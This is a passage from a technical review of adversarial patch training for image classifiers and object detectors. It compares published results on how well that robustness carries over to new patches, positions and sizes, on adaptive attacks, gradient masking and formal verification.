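If $k$ cells contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, this measure equals $k$. In the worked example, it is 15 for the concentrated network and 45 for the spread one. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor does not change it, so a network that had only become more confident would not appear to use more of the scene.

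Local logits alone can't show whether the network draws on more of the scene because, as Karjauv notes, the cells' receptive fields overlap. In ResNet-20, the receptive field of a cell in the last map is wider than the whole 32-pixel image, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ could rise just because one small region had begun to influence more cells. An experimenter could check this by covering an 8 × 8 region at every position, including the centre, and recording how far the total margin falls as a share of its clean value. If the network does draw on more of the scene, the largest fall should be smaller.

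The material used to cover a region can affect the result, as Karjauv's masked spider web showed. Repeating the test with grey, blurred and natural-texture fillings would show whether it does here. Irregular shapes would also help, because the patch-trained network was trained on square patches.

Covering one region at a time can miss evidence that appears in two places, because the network can classify the image from either copy. To plot a deletion curve, the experimenter would cover the region whose removal lowers the margin most, keep it covered, and measure again to choose the next. The margin should fall more slowly for a network that draws on more of the scene.

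**The sources of damage in an attacked image.** Here the experimenter would optimize patches against each version separately and compare every cell's margin before and after the attack, using the same wrong class both times. Let $m'_i$ be the margin after the attack, $P$ the cells under the patch and $a_i = -m'_i$ the false evidence in those cells. The fall in the total margin then splits exactly into three parts:

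$$M - M' = \sum_{i \in P} m_i + \sum_{i \in P} a_i + \sum_{i \notin P} \big(m_i - m'_i\big).$$

The first sum is the evidence the patch removed from the cells it covers, and the second is the false evidence it put there. The third is its effect on the rest of the grid. An 8 × 8 patch overlaps between 4 and 9 of the 64 cells, so the third sum could be large.

Spreading evidence more widely would change the first three measurements, which are made on clean images. Discounting would leave those about the same and reduce the damage from false evidence. A network may well do both, and the experimenter could estimate how much each contributes by combining the ordinary network's clean margins with the damage from false evidence measured in the trained network, then counting how many attacks would still succeed. The experimenter would have to express both quantities as shares of the total clean margin,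 since the two networks may produce logits of different sizes. If most of the gain in robustness remained after this substitution, the main cause would be discounting, and if most of it disappeared, the main cause would be the wider spread of evidence.

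## Whether robustness carries over to unfamiliar patches

A network that has learned only to discount familiar patterns should fail on patches of the usual size that look different.

### Patches that start from noise and from real images

Metzen and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet. They trained networks in several ways on patches of 24 × 24 pixels, then attacked each network with universal patches of the same size. Three of the attacks optimized a patch for 2,500 steps, using 64 images per step:

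- The random start begins with random pixel values.
- The real-image start begins with a photograph shrunk to the size of the patch.
- The smooth attack filters out fine detail, so the patch can contain only broad areas of colour.

They ran these attacks with seven step sizes and three momentum values and kept the lowest accuracy. A fourth attack ran alongside training and started each time from the most harmful patch from earlier epochs. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

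| Patches in training | Random start | Real-image start | Smooth | Carried over from earlier epochs | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| New patch for each image, from noise | 6 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 6 |
| New patch for each batch, from noise | 7 | 7 | 12 | 33 | 6 |
| One evolving patch, from noise | 41 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| 1,000 stored patches, from noise | 56 | 32 | 26 | 52 | 23 |
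| 1,000 stored patches, from real images | 56 | 55 | 53 | 55 | 53 |

(The worst case can be lower than every other figure in its row, presumably because Metzen and colleagues found the minimum in each run before averaging.)

The network trained on one evolving patch has 41% accuracy when the patch search starts from noise, but only 9% when it starts from a real image. Both searches can set the pixels to any values, so the same patches are available to both. The 41% therefore reflects how hard it is to reach a harmful patch from noise, and the network's accuracy against the most harmful patch of this size is at most 9%.

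The likely reason is that the training patch also began as noise and changed in small steps, so the network learned to withstand the patterns that this kind of search produces. Patches from either starting point cover the same amount of the image, in the same range of positions. If the network had become robust by using more of the scene, it should have resisted both about equally well.

Storing a thousand patches that began as noise helps, but leaves the same weakness. Accuracy falls from 56% to 32% when patches start from real images, and to 26% with smooth patches. Some protection carries over, since worst-case accuracy is 23%, compared with 2% for the ordinary network. This protection could come from using more of the scene or from recognizing a somewhat wider range of patches.

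A network trained with stored patches that start from real images doesn't have this weakness. It also resists patches that start from noise just as well as the network trained on noise does. Its worst result is only six percentage points below its clean accuracy of 59%.

The two sets of a thousand patches had the same number of target classes and the same range of step sizes, but that variety could not make up for starting points that all looked like noise. Giving each patch its own target class mattered less. Without it, accuracy under the carried-over attack fell from 55% to 50%, while accuracy under smooth patches rose from 53% to 56%. Using diverse patches is a good remedy for texture-specific learning, but mainly when the patches differ in appearance.

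Metzen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a traffic-light detector. The patches covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a real light, so they did harm mainly by making the detector report nonexistent lights. Performance was measured by mean average precision, which falls with both false and missed detections and was 0.41 on clean images. A detector trained on one evolving patch scored 0.40 under patches that started from noise, 0.29 under those that started from image crops and 0.26 under smooth ones. A detector trained on ten stored patches that started from image crops scored 0.38 at worst. Because the patches hid no lights, whatever the detector learned that was specific to texture must concern false evidence.

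### What the strongest patches look like

Metzen and colleagues place the strongest patches from each attack on a photograph of a chimpanzee. Many resemble the class that the network then predicts. A smooth patch made the ordinary network predict "police van", and two others made the network trained with a new patch per batch predict "ladybug" and "orange". A person would still call the picture a chimpanzee but can see what led to the wrong prediction.

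The network trained on one evolving patch classified the photograph correctly when the patch had started from noise. It classified the photograph as "acorn" when the patch had started from a real image, and as "European fire salamander" when the patch was smooth and had the markings of a fire salamander. The texture of a small region still determined this network's classification, as long as that texture differed from what the network had learned to withstand.

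Attacks on the most robust network produced three patches with no recognizable content, and the network still classified the chimpanzee correctly with each of them. Patches made for the other networks did not fool that network either. On the traffic-light detector trained with image crops, three different searches all produced a pattern of red and cyan that hardly fooled the detector. Longer searches would not have made the patches stronger, because they quickly stopped changing.

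A small, convincing picture of another object was therefore no longer enough to change the prediction. The network may need supporting evidence from the rest of the scene to predict a class. It may also have learned to discount small square insets, since every training image contained one. Testing with pictures blended into the scene without a square outline would help distinguish these explanations, but the published attacks all use squares.

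### Recognizing a patch from one example

To discount patches, a network must recognize them, and a single example is a poor basis for learning to do so. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) studied patch recognition separately. They trained simple classifiers to tell patched images from clean ones using features from an ordinary image network. The patches were ten ready-made designs pasted onto photographs from ImageNet and COCO.

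When the test images carried the same patch as the training images, the best classifier using VGG16 features was right about 99% of the time. Kumar and Agarwal then trained on one patch and tested on the other nine. The method that did best on familiar patches was among those whose accuracy fell the most. With VGG16 features, even the method that generalized best was right only 57% to 80% of the time, depending on the training patch. Vision transformer features raised this to between 73% and 86%, with averages of 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet.

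These detectors are separate from patch-trained classifiers, and each was trained on only one patch, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do after training on many. Still, it shows that a detector using ordinary features can identify a known patch almost perfectly without reliably recognizing patches in general. A classifier that relies on discounting patches faces the same difficulty, which may be why training on a large and varied set of patches helps so much.

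### New positions

A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so a network that learns to recognize patch textures in one corner should recognize them elsewhere too. Rao and colleagues trained a network with patches in a fixed corner and then moved the patches.

On German traffic signs, the corner-trained network misclassified 3.0% of images when the patch was in the corner used in training and 85.6% when it was placed at random. The ordinary network misclassified 95.4% with randomly placed patches, so corner training helped very little there. A network trained on randomly placed patches with random content did better, misclassifying 69.2%, although its training included no optimized patches.

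The corner-trained network evidently had not learned a general filter for patch textures. It may have learned to give that corner less weight, which is possible because a deep network can use the image borders to locate features. It also had little to learn from, since a patch in that corner produced an error rate of only 12.5% in the ordinary network.

More robustness carried over on CIFAR10. Under a fairly weak attack, the corner-trained network's error was 12.7% in the corner and 35.3% at random positions, where the ordinary network's was 99.7%. A stronger attack raised the corner-trained network's error to 63.4% in the corner and 82.1% at random positions. So the training gave this network some robustness at other positions, but not enough to withstand the stronger attack.

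Training on varied patch positions protected against corner patches better than training on corner patches alone. Under the stronger attack on CIFAR10, corner patches caused error rates of 63.4% in the network trained only on corner patches, 51.0% in one trained with random positions, and 27.9% in one trained with the full position search. Perhaps training with a fixed position allows a narrow solution that works against the training patches but fails when the attacker searches longer.

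Because the centre was protected in these tests too, they leave open whether the protection extends to a patch over the object's main features.

### New sizes and new ways of making patches

Wu and colleagues trained on rectangles of one size, covering about 10% of each face image and 5% of each traffic sign. They tested with universal square patches of five sizes. The table gives accuracy in percent for test patches covering between 5% and 25% of the image.

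| Network | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Faces, trained on 100 × 50 rectangles | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Faces, trained on 70 × 70 squares | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |
| Signs, ordinary | 75.9 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Signs, trained on 7 × 7 squares | 90.7 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 58.7 |

On faces, a patch 1.5 times as large as the training rectangle barely reduced accuracy, but a patch 2.5 times as large reduced it sharply, to 24.2% or 44.1%. On signs, accuracy declined gradually and was still 58.7% with patches five times the training size.

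Both accounts allow for this, because a larger patch with a familiar texture should be no harder to recognize, and a network that uses more of the scene can lose more of it before it fails. The collapse on faces could mean that too little of the face remained visible, since a patch covering a quarter of the image can hide both the eyes and the mouth. Wu and colleagues did not test plain grey squares of the same sizes, which would have shown how much of the collapse came from hiding the face. The patches were also not especially strong. Wu and colleagues optimized each face patch on only 27 photographs, and when it covered 5% of the image, the ordinary network was still right four times out of five.

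On Tiny ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues' full method was more accurate than the other training methods at every patch size below 40 × 40 pixels. A 40 × 40 patch covers 39% of the image, while the patches used in training covered 14%.

Gittings and colleagues tested whether robustness carries over to patches made in a new way. They trained on patches from a generator, then tested with two methods that build each patch by a long optimization. One adjusts the pixels directly, as Brown and colleagues did. The other, based on a technique called deep image prior, pushes the patch towards the patterns of natural images. With patches covering 10% of the image and optimized against the trained VGG-19, the network was right on 41.0% of images for the first method and 42.2% for the second. The ordinary network was right on 4.1% and 1.6%.

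Two rather different methods gave similar results, which supports the claim that the training does more than teach the network to ignore particular patches. But accuracy was far below the ordinary network's 69.2% on clean images, and it fell to about 15% when patches covered 25% of the image. The training included patches up to that size, so unfamiliar size can't explain the drop.

### Glasses, stickers and face masks

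Wu and colleagues trained with rectangles meant to stand in for attacks of other shapes. This training more than tripled accuracy on stop signs attacked with several small stickers. It also protected the face classifier from eyeglass frames, which form a thin outline across the face, much better than small-perturbation training did.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, then tested how far this protection extends. (Vorobeychik, one of the three authors of the rectangle method, also worked on this study.) They retrained five face-recognition networks on rectangles and attacked them in three ways:

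- Eyeglass frames, with every pixel inside the frame free to change.
- Stickers on the forehead and both cheeks, covering about 20% of the image, again with every pixel free.
- A face mask printed with a grid of 16 × 8 coloured cells, which the attack bends to fit the face.

Before retraining, the masks caused errors on 99% to 100% of the photographs. After retraining, they still caused errors more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. One of these four, VGGFace, correctly classified more than 70% of photographs with frames or stickers but remained very vulnerable to masks.

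The mask attack sets only 128 colours, while the frame and sticker attacks can change thousands of pixels, so greater freedom can't explain its success. The coarse pattern may have been unfamiliar to the network, much as smooth patches were to the networks that Metzen and colleagues trained on noise. A mask also hides evidence from the nose, mouth and chin, an area that a single training rectangle would seldom cover completely. Tong and colleagues do not report a test with a plain mask, which would have separated these effects.

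The fifth network, FaceNet, showed the reverse pattern. Retraining reduced the success rate of the masks from 100% to 24%, but frames and stickers still succeeded more often than that. So this network could usually identify the person from the visible upper part of the face. The same training left different networks vulnerable to different objects, so it is risky to infer general robustness from one network and one kind of object. The test set had one photograph for each of 100 people, so small differences mean little, but the differences here are large.

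### Printed patches

Printing and photographing a patch changes its colours, sharpness and angle. Gittings and colleagues printed one patch designed to make VGG-19 classify images as "potpie", placed it on or near objects from 47 ImageNet classes, and took 126 photographs with a phone.

| Answer | Ordinary network | Patch-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| "Potpie" | 84 | 5 |
| Correct class | 9 | 71 |
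| Any other class | 33 | 50 |

The attack's reported success rate fell from 90.3% to 6.6%, excluding the photographs in the last row. Over all 126 photographs, the patch made the ordinary network output "potpie" 67% of the time, compared with 4% for the adversarially trained network. Correct answers rose from 7% to 56%.

The training clearly carried over to this printed patch, but the trained network still misclassified 55 photographs. Some of those errors may not be due to the patch, since phone pictures of everyday objects can be hard to classify. Photographs of the same objects without the patch would have shown how many were not. The experiment also used only one patch, and Gittings and colleagues do not say that they optimized it against the trained network.

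### From image-specific to universal patches

Two results on universal patches seem to contradict each other, though the experiments differ in almost every setting that matters. Rao and colleagues trained a network on patches built separately for each image, and it also resisted universal patches, with an error of 9.1% compared with 74.8% for the ordinary network. Metzen and colleagues also trained a network on image-specific patches, but it classified only 6% of images correctly under universal patches.

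| | Rao and colleagues | Metzen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | CIFAR10, 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes |
| Share of image under the patch | 6.25% | 14% |
| Patch may cover the centre | No | Yes |
| Attack steps in training | 25, with a position search | 5, at a random position |
| Universal attack | One target class reported | Several starts and many settings, worst result kept |
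| Error of the ordinary network | 74.8% | 98% |
| Error of the trained network | 9.1% | 94% |

Metzen and colleagues trained on much weaker patches because they used fewer optimization steps, many of them very small. They drew a step size for each image evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.0001 and 0.1, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Half of the step sizes were therefore below about 0.003. Five steps of that size can move a pixel by at most 0.016, so in half the training images the patch was still almost pure noise. Training on such patches is close to training on random content, which gave the control network of Rao and colleagues almost no protection on CIFAR10.

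Small steps are only part of the explanation. The network trained with a new patch for each batch used steps of 0.2, large enough for a pixel to reach any value in five steps, and its worst-case accuracy was also 6%. Five coarse steps from noise seem too few to produce a strong training patch when 128 images share the patch.

However, the universal attack of Rao and colleagues was weak, leaving a quarter of the ordinary network's answers correct, while their image-specific attack left none. It barely raised the trained network's error, from 8.8% on clean images to 9.1%. In the tests by Metzen and colleagues, only a few attack settings did much damage to the network trained on image-specific patches when the search began from noise, so an evaluator who tried just one setting could easily have judged that network robust.

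Any universal patch could also be used as an image-specific patch, so the best universal patch cannot cause more errors than the best image-specific ones. In tests by Rao and colleagues, the strongest image-specific attack caused an error rate of 45.1%. If that attack came close to the worst case, a better universal attack would cause an error rate between their universal result of 9.1% and roughly 45%, well below the 94% on Tiny ImageNet.

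The two results are therefore compatible. Training on image-specific patches can protect against universal ones if the training patches are strong. This fits the face results of Wu and colleagues, whose networks trained on image-specific rectangles with 50 attack steps and then resisted universal patches of similar size. Larger patches and more classes probably also made the Tiny ImageNet task harder, but nobody seems to have varied these factors separately.

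### Textures that cover the whole object

Clothing printed with an adversarial pattern can cover most of a person, far more than a training patch covers. The evidence on such clothing comes from object detectors and may not apply directly to classifiers. Li and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN detector on everyday scenes and tested whether it could still find people under three attacks: a small patch, clothing with a repeating texture, and clothing with a camouflage-like pattern. The table gives average precision in percent, which reflects both missed people and false detections.

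| Training | Small patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Small perturbations only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and small perturbations | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected patch pieces and small perturbations | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

(A second table in the paper gives 63.3 for the last method against the repeating texture.)

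Training on square patches alone gave practically no protection against adversarial clothing. It did not help against small patches either, possibly because the training patches were restricted. In the standard setup, their pixels could change by at most 64 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the object remained partly visible underneath. The test patches had no such limit. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about training on freely optimized patches.

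Adding square patches to small-perturbation training improved the result against small patches by 16.7 percentage points. But it reduced precision against clothing, from 30.5% to 24.9% for the repeating texture and from 39.6% to 19.5% for camouflage. Training on one shape can apparently make a network less robust to others.

Li and colleagues got much better results with their full method, which divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, so the training patches vary in shape from image to image. But varying the shape was not enough by itself. When they kept a random half of the squares, precision was 14.2% against the repeating texture and 47.0% against camouflage. Compared with the full method, using gradients to select single pixels instead of squares raised precision against camouflage to 59.4% but lowered it against the repeating texture to 20.4%.

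Training on larger patches did not solve the problem. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the training patch's width lowered precision from 50.8% to 24.6% against the repeating texture and from 78.3% to 63.4% against small patches.

The small perturbations may help by making the features in each region harder to push towards a wrong answer, whatever pattern an attacker uses. This would limit false evidence even if the network neither recognized the patch nor used more of the scene. Neither of the two accounts includes this possibility.

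The benefit again depended on the network. After the full training, FCOS, another convolutional detector, reached 55.1% against the repeating texture but only 26.0% against camouflage. DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, reached only 16.8% against the texture but 56.8% against camouflage. Li and colleagues also ran Faster R-CNN on four videos of people wearing real printed clothing of both kinds. The ordinary version often failed to detect the people, while the adversarially trained one found them in most frames.

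## How much robustness survives adaptive attacks

High accuracy under attack can mean that training has left few patches that fool the network, or that the attack was too weak to find them. Evaluators use adaptive attacks to tell the difference. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack after the defence is completely specified. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) develops new attacks on thirteen defences. It adds that a technique may have merit even if its first evaluation was poor, but that a convincing claim of merit requires a strong adaptive evaluation.

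Adapting an attack to a patch-trained classifier mostly means optimizing patches against its final weights and searching thoroughly enough, because the classifier has no separate filter to bypass.

### What an evaluation has to vary

The number of attack steps limits how far a patch can develop from its starting pattern. Restarts help because a gradient-based search can get stuck on a weak patch when stronger ones exist. The starting pattern matters too. For example, Tiny ImageNet networks resisted patches that began as noise but failed against patches that began as photographs.

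Position can change the result even when the patch stays the same. Kimhi and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on small perturbations by pasting a ready-made keyboard patch onto images. The patch caused errors on 14% of the images when a rule chose among four preset positions, 21% when the position was random, and 26% when the patch was on the object.

The evaluator must also choose a loss, which defines what counts as damage. Metzen and colleagues attacked their traffic-light detectors with three losses, one of which ignored false detections to focus the attack on hiding real lights. Smooth patches were the most effective at making the trained detectors report nonexistent lights, but poor at hiding real ones. Smooth patches lowered the ordinary detector's recall, the share of real lights it found, only from 0.47 to 0.43, while patches that started from noise lowered it to 0.37.

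Evaluators then have to combine the results of several attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the worst result for each image before averaging. If $c(x,a)$ is 1 when the network classifies image $x$ correctly under attack $a$ and 0 otherwise, robust accuracy over $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\,\min_{a}\,c(x,a).$$

Suppose two attacks each fool the network on 30% of the images, but on different ones. Accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but 40% if an image counts as correct only when the network classifies it correctly under both attacks. Universal patches need a different rule because the attacker has to use the same patch on every image. The evaluator calculates the accuracy over all images for each patch and reports the lowest.

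### Longer attacks on CIFAR10

Rao and colleagues attacked four of their CIFAR10 networks with increasing numbers of steps, using randomly positioned patches and three restarts per attack. The table gives robust error in percent.

| Patches in training | 10 steps | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Random content | 54.7 | 76.1 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 |
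| Optimized, fixed corner | 31.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 |
| Optimized, random positions | 16.4 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 |

The network in the last row was trained against 25-step attacks. Its error hardly changes between 10 and 100 steps, so an evaluator who stopped at 100, four times the number used in training, could have concluded that the error had levelled off at about 18%. At 1,000 steps, the error is more than three times as high and still rising by almost four percentage points per 100 steps.

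On this network, a few long attack runs do more damage than many short ones. Thirty restarts of 100 steps produce an error of only 33.0%, while three restarts of 1,000 steps, the same total, produce 57.2%. On the corner-trained network, the two settings give similar errors (71.2% and 73.9%). Training at random positions seems to have removed most of the harmful patches that a short search from noise can reach, but left many that take a longer search to find.

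The short and long runs also fool the network on partly different images. When Rao and colleagues counted an image as an error if any of the 33 runs, short or long, succeeded, the error rose to 60.9%.

### Results at full strength

Rao and colleagues used the same combination of runs for their main results. The CIFAR10 figures come from 1,000 test images. Rows show networks, and columns show rules for placing the patch during the attack.

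| Patches in training, CIFAR10 | Fixed | Random | Random-direction search | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random content | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Optimized, fixed | 63.4 | 82.1 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| Optimized, random | 51.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Optimized, random-direction search | 40.4 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| Optimized, full search | 27.9 | 39.6 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

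Full-search training clearly helps, but the network still fails on almost half the images. A weaker attack would have hidden its advantage over the other training methods. With 50 steps and three restarts, a full-search attack produced errors of 25.7%, 26.0% and 24.4% for the last three networks, and searching for positions during training would have seemed to achieve almost nothing. At full strength, the errors are 63.3%, 62.8% and 45.1%. Sampling error on 1,000 images is about three points either way, but Rao and colleagues trained each network only once.

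On the German traffic signs, errors are much lower for the networks trained on optimized patches in varied positions. The network trained on patches in a fixed corner does slightly worse than on CIFAR10 once the patch can move:

| Patches in training, traffic signs | Fixed | Random | Random-direction search | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Random content | 6.7 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
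| Optimized, fixed | 3.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| Optimized, random | 3.4 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| Optimized, random-direction search | 3.1 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Optimized, full search | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The ordinary network fails on 98.8% of the signs once the patch can move, so Rao and colleagues' suggestion that signs are generally harder to attack doesn't hold for it. Signs become harder to attack than CIFAR10 images after training with varied patch positions. Part of this difference comes from the task itself, since the full-search network misclassifies 8.8% of clean CIFAR10 images and 2.7% of clean signs. The attack raises these error rates by about 36 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 8 on the signs.

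The protected centre probably explains some of the rest. It contains a sign's distinguishing symbol, so a patch on a sign image mostly has to work by adding false evidence. An animal or vehicle in a CIFAR10 image can extend into the border, where a patch can also hide part of it. Rao and colleagues did not publish a step-by-step comparison for the signs, so it is unclear whether 10.6% would rise further with a longer attack.

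Even the full-strength attack could underestimate the true errors on both datasets, because it starts only from random pixels and uses the same loss and type of search as the training.

### Patches made for the old network and the new one

Gittings and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks with patches optimized against the ordinary network and with new patches optimized against the adversarially trained one. Each attack used 1,000 steps and five restarts, with random positions and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. The table shows percent accuracy against patches made by optimizing pixels directly.

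| Network | Image covered | Ordinary network | Trained network, old patches | Trained network, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 10% | 4.1 | 64.2 | 41.0 |
| VGG-19 | 25% | 0.6 | 49.5 | 14.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 10% | 6.8 | 68.4 | 51.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 1.4 | 54.1 | 23.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10% | 9.3 | 75.0 | 60.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 25% | 2.3 | 64.2 | 35.0 |

Old and new patches of the same size hide about the same amount of the scene, so the gap in VGG-19's accuracy between them, 23 points at 10% coverage and 35 points at 25%, must come from the patches' content. At 10% coverage, the old patches lower VGG-19's accuracy by only 8 points from its clean level of 72.5%. A plain obstruction of that size might do similar damage, though Gittings and colleagues did not test one.

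The new patches rarely produce the attacker's target class. At 10% coverage, the trained VGG-19 predicts that class on 5.3% of images, compared with 91.0% for the ordinary network under its own patches. More than half of the trained network's predictions are other wrong classes. An attack optimized to cause any misclassification might produce more errors.

The test also used the same ten target classes that the generator had imitated during training. An attacker could choose any of the other 990 ImageNet classes, for which the network had seen no imitations. The reported accuracies are therefore probably too high.

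Comparisons between defences can mislead for a similar reason. Gittings and colleagues tested two defences that clean up the image before classifying it, but only with patches made for the undefended network, because gradients do not usually pass through the cleaning step. With Inception-ResNet-v2 at 25% coverage, one of these defences had an accuracy of 36.5%, while the patch-trained network reached 64.2% against the same patches. Patch training's lower figure of 35.0% comes from patches made for the patch-trained network, so it is not comparable with the 36.5%.

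### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack works only if the gradients point towards more harmful patches. Training can leave a network with gradients that are close to zero or that change direction erratically from one patch to the next. The attack then fails to find harmful patches even though they exist. This effect, called gradient masking, can make a vulnerable network look robust.

One way to check whether a network only hides its gradients is to attack it with patches optimized against another network. If it does, these transferred patches should fool it more often than patches optimized against the network itself. Gittings and colleagues found the reverse and concluded that their training does more than hide the gradient. However, their transferred patches came from the ordinary network, which their patch generator was first trained to fool, so the training may have prepared the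 classifier for such patches. Patches from another patch-trained network would provide a stronger test.

Metzen and colleagues also checked robustness with Patch-RS, a random search that tries changes to a patch and needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. The table shows percent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet under Patch-RS and in the worst case over all their gradient-based attacks.

| Patches in training | Worst gradient attack | Patch-RS |
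|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4.8 |
| New patch for each image | 6 | 22.9 |
| New patch for each batch | 6 | 25.5 |
| One evolving patch | 9 | 26.7 |
| 1,000 stored patches, from real images | 53 | 56.9 |

Patch-RS did less damage than the gradient attacks, whereas it should have done more if masked gradients explained the 53% in the last row. This is good evidence that training on a thousand stored patches really made the network more robust.

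Used as the only test, however, Patch-RS would be misleading, because it makes the three weaker training methods look three to four times as robust as they are. Gradient attacks can also overstate robustness. When the search began from noise, only a few of the 21 combinations of step size and momentum did much damage to the networks trained on a new patch for each image or batch. No combination brought accuracy below 50% for the network trained on stored patches. When results vary widely across settings, the evaluator may not have found the most damaging one.

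The network trained on one evolving patch shows a possible sign of gradient masking. Its accuracy was 41% under the gradient search that started from noise but 26.7% under Patch-RS, so gradients near random noise were apparently a poor guide to harmful patches. Metzen and colleagues do not state whether Patch-RS fitted a separate patch to each image, which would make it a stronger threat and could explain part of the difference.

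### Attacks that stop improving

Longer attacks sometimes uncover few additional errors. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) includes new tests of Wu and colleagues' rectangle training. A traffic-sign network trained with the exhaustive position search was 91.8% accurate under a 100-step sticker attack and 90.8% accurate after 1,000 steps. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 32.5% to 24.3%. On faces, lengthening the eyeglass attack from 100 to 300 steps lowered the rectangle-trained network's accuracy from 89.8% to 85.9%. Both attacks alter pixels in a fixed place on the object, which leaves less to search for than in Rao and colleagues' tests.

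In the same work's ImageNet experiments, patches covering 5% of the image reduced accuracy to 0.1% for the ordinary network, 12.0% for one trained on small perturbations and 50.6% for the one trained on rectangles. But the rectangle-trained network's clean accuracy was only 62.0%, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary one. This loss is much larger than those reported in other patch-training experiments, which suggests that results on small images may understate how much the training reduces clean accuracy on ImageNet.

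*REAP* (2022), a benchmark that places patches on traffic signs in realistic scenes, tests patch-trained models for gradient masking and memorization of training patches. It attacks them with patches transferred from other models and with patches optimized for each sign instead of for a whole class of signs. All the attacks had limited success, and against one model the per-sign patches succeeded only 3% of the time. *REAP* tentatively concludes that the models are truly robust on this task. The result may not carry over to more varied objects, since most of Rao and colleagues' patch-trained networks did better on traffic signs than on CIFAR10.

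### Attacking again after retraining

The newest experiments with repeated attacks, from 2025 and 2026, use object detectors. Nobody seems to have published a comparable adaptive evaluation of patch-trained classifiers in those years.

Lee and colleagues retrained a YOLOv5 detector on images carrying patches from a fixed set of 50. They measured attack success as the share of objects the detector missed. Retraining reduced attack success with the same patches from 62.1% to 16.2%, a drop of about 46 points. When they optimized new patches against the retrained detector, success rose to 58.8%, about 3 points below the rate before retraining.

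Even the 16.2% may be misleading. The retrained detector's average precision was 0.755 on images with familiar patches, but only 0.468 on clean images. A patch should not make objects easier to find, so either the patched test images overlapped with the training images, or the detector had learned to use patches as a clue to where objects are.

The patches in this experiment did not change as the detector trained, so it could memorize them. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested whether repeating the process would help. They optimized patches against a YOLOv10 detector, retrained the detector on them, optimized new patches against the result, and continued for five rounds. To separate the effect of a patch's content from the effect of covering part of a person, they measured damage as

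$$\Delta AP = AP_{\text{grey}} - AP_{\text{patch}},$$

where $AP_{\text{grey}}$ is the detector's average precision for people when grey squares cover them and $AP_{\text{patch}}$ is its precision when optimized patches of the same size do.

When each round of training used one new patch and no earlier ones, the damage averaged 0.10 over all pairings of detectors and patches. With three new patches per round, each detector was more robust to its own training patches but had lost some of its robustness to the previous round's patches. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set prevented this loss. Bayer and colleagues still conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to protect the detector efficiently.

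Precision under grey squares was 0.52 for the ordinary detector and hardly changed after two rounds, at 0.52 without the earlier patches and 0.54 with them. The detectors had therefore learned something about the content of patches, but little about recognizing a person from fewer visible parts. Training used only a handful of patches, compared with the thousand evolving ones that worked on Tiny ImageNet.

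### What can be proved

Attacks can only show that a network is vulnerable, while the goal of formal verification is to prove that no permitted change to an image will alter the network's answer. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verification method that avoids checking every patch position separately.

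They divide the image into small groups of pixels. The attacker may choose $k$ groups and change each by at most $\varepsilon$, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Checking every choice of groups quickly becomes too slow, so they replace the choice with a single condition,

$$\sum_{g}\lVert \Delta_g\rVert_2 \le k\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta_g$ is the change to group $g$. Every attack that the original rules allow also meets this condition, so a proof that covers all changes meeting it covers the original attacks too. The method then computes an upper limit on how far a wrong class's score can exceed the correct one's. If the limit is not above zero, no permitted attack can produce that wrong class. The price is that the condition also admits changes that no real patch could make, so the method fails to verify some images that are in fact safe.

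Nakagawa and colleagues tested the method on 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with $k=1$ and networks trained on small perturbations. They verified 91% of the digits for a network with two hidden layers of 20 units (roughly 16,000 weights), compared with 70% for the best earlier method. For a network with three hidden layers of 100 units (roughly 100,000 weights), they verified 69%, compared with 4%.

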